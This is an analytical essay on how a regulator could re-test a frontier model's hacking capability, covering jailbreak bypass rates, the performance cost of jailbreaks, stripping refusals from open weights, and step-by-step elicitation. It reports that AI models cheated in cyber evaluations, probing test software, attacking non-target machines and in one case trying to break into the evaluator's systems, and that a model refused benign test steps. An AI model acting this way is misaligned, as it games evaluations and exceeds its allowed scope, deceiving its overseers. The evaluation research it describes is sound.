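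This probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals while CAISI saw many. A request to sabotage a hospital is easy to recognise as malicious, but a request to build an exploit for a browser flaw might come from the people who are fixing it. A developer that tested its safeguards only on openly malicious requests could report good results even if the model would help with most of the work of an attack.

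CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability or safeguards. The model is hard to place in the table because Z.ai may have tested it privately or not at all, and missing results aren't the same as a low score that turned out to be wrong. A regulator with the power to demand documents would start by asking whether Z.ai had run any tests.

Z.ai publicly warned in August 2026 that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The following month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.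 The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it would be good for someone else to measure the bypass rates too. If the figures are right, they show that the safeguards failed, not that Z.ai missed the ability, which it had already announced.

### Whether getting past safeguards makes the model worse

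A jailbreak can make a model's answers less useful. If that happens in a re-test, the regulator will underestimate what the model can do.

The loss is hard to measure because a model that refuses a question gives no ordinary answer to compare with the jailbroken one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by training models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as maths and biology, where the right answers are easy to check. The loss, which they named the "jailbreak tax", ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack.

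Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, then tested newer models from Anthropic, where they work. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer anyway. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They calculated the loss as:

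loss = (score without the jailbreak − score with it) / score without it

The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall.

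Zhu and colleagues found a 40% average loss in a preliminary test on an agent task, using some of the jailbreaks and a helpful-only variant of Opus 4.6. This figure may be more relevant to a hacking dispute, because long attacks consist of many steps and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. But it comes from a single experiment, and the researchers didn't test what caused the loss.

The best attack in the study, a method that AISI had announced in February 2026, got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on the three protected models. It reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2%.

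Here is what a regulator would see if a model that scores 55% without safeguards had to work through each kind of jailbreak:

| Loss from the jailbreak | Score in the re-test |
|---|---|
| 2% (best attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort) | about 54% |
| 7.7% (average attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort) | about 51% |
| 33.1% (average attack, Haiku 4.5) | about 37% |
| 40% (preliminary agent test) | 33% |

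Either of the two larger losses would lead the regulator to wrongly put the model below the 40% threshold, so a low score through a jailbreak doesn't clear the developer. That score may be a fair estimate of what an attacker with the same jailbreak would get, but another attacker may have a better jailbreak.

A high score obtained this way is much stronger evidence that the developer missed a capability. If the regulator gets 55% from the public version after the developer reported 20% for its helpful-only variant, refusals can't explain the gap, because the developer's test had hardly any. The re-test would have found both weak safeguards and a capability the developer missed.

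Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, although the study covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the filters Anthropic now uses, so the averages partly describe attacks that wouldn't work in practice.

CAISI saw something similar in its GLM-5.2 tests, where public jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the model's answers. An evaluator who only counts how often a model stops refusing can therefore overstate the danger. For biology, CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

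### When anyone can remove the safeguards

The table's column on whether the safeguards held is of little use for a model with public weights. Filters, monitoring and bans on users work only while the developer controls access to the model. Refusals trained into the model remain in the weights, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Once the weights are public, the developer can never add other controls or withdraw the model.

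If the developer signed the EU's Code, its assessment almost certainly had to cover the model without its safeguards. The Code requires elicitation to match what the relevant misuse actors could do, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the refusals. The unrestricted model and further training are therefore both in P from the day of release.

The developer might reply that the Code mentions a helpful-only variant only if one exists, and that it never made one. This defense is weaker for a model with public weights than for a closed one. If outsiders can easily remove the refusals, the developer could have done so before release, with its own staff and better knowledge of the model. It also can't claim that the problem was unforeseeable, as it could with a scaffold invented six months after release.

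Under the American state laws, the answer would depend more on what the developer promised. If its framework said it would assess the model "as released", the state might struggle to show that the developer had to test anything else. But publishing a claim that the model's safeguards "prevent" cyber-attacks would be risky for a developer about to let everyone download the model.

The developer of a model with public weights should have assumed that someone would strip out its refusals, so a re-test that does this doesn't reveal a failure of mitigation in the ordinary sense. It matters more whether the developer should have released the weights at all, given what the model could do without refusals. If the developer's own unrestricted test had shown 55%, it would have had to justify the release on other grounds, such as similar models already being available.

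Some safeguards, such as filtering the training data, may be harder to remove than refusals. A developer that relies on such filtering should try to undo it before release and report how much ability comes back.

Work on filters during the two-week delay for GLM-5.3 can protect people who use Z.ai's hosted service or deter casual misuse, but it can't restrict someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

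Ordinary government tests don't establish how dangerous an open model can be at its worst. AISI thinks its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly underestimate the models' capabilities because it didn't tune its methods to them. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound, since it measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

The regulator also has fewer remedies when a model is open. It can require the developer of a closed model to strengthen a filter for every user. It can order the developer of an open model to stop distributing the weights, but that won't affect copies already downloaded. Missing an ability in an assessment is therefore more serious for an open model, because the developer's only chance to act on it was before release.

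### Records that show what the re-test found

To tell a failed safeguard from a missed ability, somebody needs to know what each side switched off and what the developer knew. The useful records are:

- the system-level and model-level safeguards that were active in each attempt, on both sides;
- every refusal, with the point in the attempt at which it happened and how the testers scored it;
- the developer's dated capability results, including those it didn't publish;
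- the time that experts spent trying to get past the safeguards, with the number of tries and the success rate;
- scores on the same tasks with and without the safeguards, so that a reader can see how much the bypass itself cost.

Dated test results are the most important evidence of whether the developer missed anything. If an internal report from before the release gives 55%, the regulator hasn't found a hidden ability, even if its result surprised the public. The case would then be about the safeguards, or why the company published a lower figure.

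Evaluators need to check for refusals carefully, because an agent may work for hundreds of steps and then refuse one command. A program that searches only the final message for an apology will miss that refusal. Evaluators have to read the transcripts or use software that helps them find the important parts. AISI has released open-source tools for this, including Transect, which lets evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

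Reading the re-test's records can also show that it found neither a weak safeguard nor a missed ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the model got the flag by exploiting a fault in the test, the regulator should correct the model's score before arguing about either duty.

The notes on how the testers got past the safeguards need more protection than the rest of the file, because publishing them would help attackers. But the developer of a closed model should immediately get enough detail to fix the weakness. If the regulator waits until its preliminary findings are ready, people could go on misusing the model for months.

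## How a re-test could separate carelessness from extra effort

Because the regulator in the invented dispute made three changes at once, its 55% can't show which one mattered. It could find out by starting from the developer's test and moving towards its own, one change at a time:

1. Get the snapshot that the developer tested, with its scaffold, settings, grading code and logs.
2. Repeat the developer's test exactly.
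3. Make one change, run the whole suite again, and keep that change while making the next one.
4. Establish when each new method was first public, and when developers commonly used it.
5. Read transcripts at every step, looking for cheating and scoring errors.
6. Have a second team repeat the results on which the case depends.

The European Commission's Code of Practice already suggests something similar to developers. One way it lists to show that a result is sound is to vary individual parts of the test, such as the strength of the prompts or the safeguards. It also suggests showing that a test is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office the data, code and elicitation methods. A signatory that did this has already given the regulator much of what it needs for the first step.

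The exact repeat checks everything the two sides think they agree on. If it gave 35%, the regulator would have to ask about discarded attempts, a faulty server or the wrong snapshot before asking about tokens.

But an exact repeat also reproduces the developer's mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict grader that led to a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5. If the developer's grading program rejected correct flags, the repeat will produce the same low score. Before changing anything else, the regulator should therefore check the grading by hand and rescore the transcripts if necessary, which takes very little effort.

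The regulator should also report the changes that didn't raise the score, as the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to do. If the regulator tried fifteen prompts and only one raised the score, a competent team could easily have missed that one.

### Putting a date on a method

Each method has at least two relevant dates: when it was first published and when developers began to use it commonly. If a method was in common use before the model's release, the developer should have a good reason for leaving it out. If nobody had published it by then, the developer can't be blamed unless it had the method in-house. Methods that were published but not yet in common use are harder to judge, though under the EU's standard a developer can't dismiss a published method just because few others used it.

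It is easy to tell when basic scaffold features were publicly recommended. In guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) recommended using the best available scaffolding, with at least a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's memory. A developer whose scaffold lacked either feature in 2026 was almost two years behind that advice.

Common use is harder to establish because few companies describe their methods. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found reported elicitation methods for only three, so a method called "common" may be common only among those three. OpenAI reported best-of-12 results on hacking tasks, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests. The institute found no reported methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

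Academic papers are less helpful than one might expect, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited stated when the researchers had run the tests. Publications also give limits in different units, such as hours or numbers of steps. To convert these into tokens, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own runs had used by the time they reached the published limit. A regulator that wants to call some token budget "common" will probably have to do the same.

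### The dispute, one change at a time

Suppose the developer tested and released its model in January 2026, when other developers commonly allowed about 10 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks. In September, the regulator works through the steps and gets these scores:

| Test | Score | Gain in points | Could the developer have done this in January? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test, repeated exactly | 21% | – | It did |
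| Budget raised to 10 million tokens | 33% | 12 | Yes, the budget was common |
| Developer's own helpful-only variant | 43% | 10 | Yes, it had the variant |
| Budget raised to 50 million tokens | 51% | 8 | Yes, but the public evidence for doing so came later |
| Scaffold published in June | 55% | 4 | No |

The difference between the developer's 20% and the regulator's repeat of the same test is small enough to be chance, so the developer reported its test accurately and the regulator is testing the right model. The other 34 points come from the four changes.

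The 12 points from the 10-million-token budget count against the developer because its competitors were already using that budget. Using it for the whole suite would have cost the developer at most about $8,000 more, at $3 per million tokens.

Testing the helpful-only variant also counts as ordinary care, though the regulator might struggle to prove that developers commonly used such variants in hacking tests. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic reported using them in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI didn't say which of its tests used them. But this developer had already made one, and the Code expects testers to be given it where appropriate.

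These two changes raise the score to 43%, above the 40% threshold. The developer could therefore have discovered in January that its model needed stronger protection, using methods it had or should have had. The regulator's case rests on the 43% score and would be just as strong without the 55% result.

The 50-million-token budget is harder to judge, because anyone could have bought the tokens in January, but AISI and Irregular didn't publish their evidence that hacking scores keep rising at such budgets until March. The developer might have seen this earlier in its own logs, but the table doesn't show whether it did. Without evidence that it did, this step shouldn't count against the January test. The regulator doesn't need the step anyway, since the model had already passed the threshold, and relying on it would only give the developer something to dispute.

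The June scaffold doesn't count because the developer couldn't have used it.

Both later scores still matter for the developer's duty to keep its safety report up to date and for how strong its safeguards need to be now. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that developers rerun capability tests as scaffolding and training methods advance.

If the developer had never made a helpful-only variant and had no good way to get around refusals, the January methods would have reached only 33%. The small budget might still have been a breach, but the regulator couldn't say that a proper test would have crossed the threshold.

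### Why the order of the changes matters

The table gives the larger budget 12 points and the helpful-only variant 10. If the regulator had made those two changes in the opposite order, it would have credited them differently. Suppose it also ran the variant with the developer's original budget:

| | Ordinary model | Helpful-only variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 21% | 25% |
| 10 million tokens | 33% | 43% |

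If the regulator switches to the variant first, the variant accounts for 4 points and the budget for 18. This could happen if the ordinary model tends to refuse late in an attack. With a small budget, most attempts end before the step the model would refuse, so removing the refusals hardly helps. Gringras and Salahshoor note that elicitation factors interact in this way and can also compensate for one another.

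A fair way to divide the credit is to average over every possible order:

share of a change = average over all orders of (score just after the change − score just before it)

Here the budget gets (12 + 18) / 2 = 15 points and the variant gets (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Economists call this the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. The drawback is that the regulator has to test every combination, which means eight combinations for three on-or-off changes.

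Averaging works less well when some of the methods didn't exist in January. Suppose the regulator had added the June scaffold first, and the score had risen from 21% to 31%, then to 39% with 10 million tokens, 48% with the variant and 55% with 50 million tokens. The two changes available in January, the 10 million tokens and the variant, would account for only 17 points. The developer could add those to the 21% and claim that a proper January test would have given 38%, just under the threshold.

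That 38% isn't the result of any test. The regulator can avoid the problem by trying all the January methods together, without any later ones, which gives 43% whichever of the two it adds first. Nobody needs to divide up the credit to decide whether a proper test would have crossed the threshold. The averages are useful only for narrower questions, such as which of the two omissions was more serious.

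The developer should have fixed both omissions. It might also point out that neither mattered alone, since fixing just one would have given 25% or 33%, but that isn't much of a defence.

### When the model cheated

The 43% score is only just above the threshold. If one in fourteen successes was false, the true score would be about 40%, so the regulator has to check how the model got its flags.

Cheating is common enough to make this a concern. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran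 code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

These figures cover detected attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI treats them as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no success in those results came from undetected cheating.

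Without such checks, cheating can raise a score substantially. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 exercises from Cybench, with internet access and no instruction against cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten exercises and cheated on eight of them.

A regulator should not count every cheated success as a failure, though. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises, only eight of them cleanly. When the researchers told it not to look up the flag or the solution, it passed 20, all cleanly. It had apparently cheated on many exercises that it could solve honestly. A regulator that finds cheating should therefore close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

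A test result can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon at 50% reliability as about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

Cheating is also likely to affect some steps of a re-test more than others. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models' attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest problems, which are often the ones a larger budget adds to the score. According to *CheatBench* (2026), the tools a model may use and the software around it affect how much cheating testers measure. So some of the four points from the June scaffold could come from giving the model a better way to find the answer instead of solving the problem. The regulator can't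 assume that the other steps are free of cheating because the first one is.

Asking the model isn't a reliable check, since the models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, since Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. Kouremetis and colleagues used another AI model as a judge, but it missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than about 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human review.

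Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest which transcripts to read first, including successes that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The regulator should read failures too. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low Cybench score and found that the model had refused some steps as "too dangerous". The runs had the same 2.5-million-token limit as the developer's.

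### What the developer knew

Even if the 43% holds up, it can't show what the developer's staff knew or why they stopped. The regulator would get the same result in each of these cases:

- Nobody on the team thought of using the helpful-only variant.
- The team used the variant, but a broken tool kept the score down to 28% and nobody noticed.
- The team measured 43%, and a manager told them to report the run with refusals instead.

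The first looks like negligence, the second may be an honest mistake, and the third is deliberate. To tell them apart, the regulator needs documents from before the release:

- the test plan, with every later change and the reason for it;
- the rule for when to stop testing, and the date when somebody wrote it;
- the developer's own effort curves, including those it didn't publish;
- warnings from staff or outside testers, and the replies;
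- requests for more tokens, more time or the helpful-only variant, and who refused them;
- drafts of the safety report.

If the documents show that a developer planned to use 10 million tokens but, a week before launch, cut that to 2.5 million, the developer would have a lot to explain. The documents can also help the developer, for example by showing that its engineers re-ran a sample of failures with a larger token budget before they stopped testing.

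The Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and of their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method. But they don't have to keep this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A justification compiled after the re-test is much weaker evidence than a record written when the decision was made, so the regulator should ask for the original records as well.

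### Cost, lost software and secret tasks

At $3 per million tokens, the five tests in the table would cost at most about $130,000. At the average price AISI paid per attempt, they would cost less than $18,000. Staff time may be a bigger problem, because five tests with 355 attempts each produce 1,775 transcripts, and one person would need almost 600 hours to read them all at 20 minutes each.

The regulator can save work by reading every success near the threshold and only a sample of the rest. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still considers it an open question whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice.

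A lost scaffold is harder to deal with. The regulator could rebuild it from the developer's description and compare its results with the developer's task by task, because a matching total could be a coincidence. If that fails, the regulator can use a good public scaffold from January. It couldn't then explain the developer's 20%, but it could still estimate what a competent team would have found, which may be enough.

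The developer already knows the tasks in its own suite, so the European Commission would have little reason to protect their secrecy by having the developer's logging switched off during the exact repeat. However, solutions to known tasks may be online or in the model's training data. A second team could check whether this affected the results by running the January methods on new, secret tasks of similar difficulty. The developer's outside experts could then inspect that test.

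The later steps can also be dangerous. In one exercise with 122 runs, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to reflect what a capable attacker could do. AISI has separately listed an incident report about a routine cyber test in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer and stops the model from looking up solutions. But if the developer's original test allowed internet access, removing it is another change whose effect the regulator has to measure separately.
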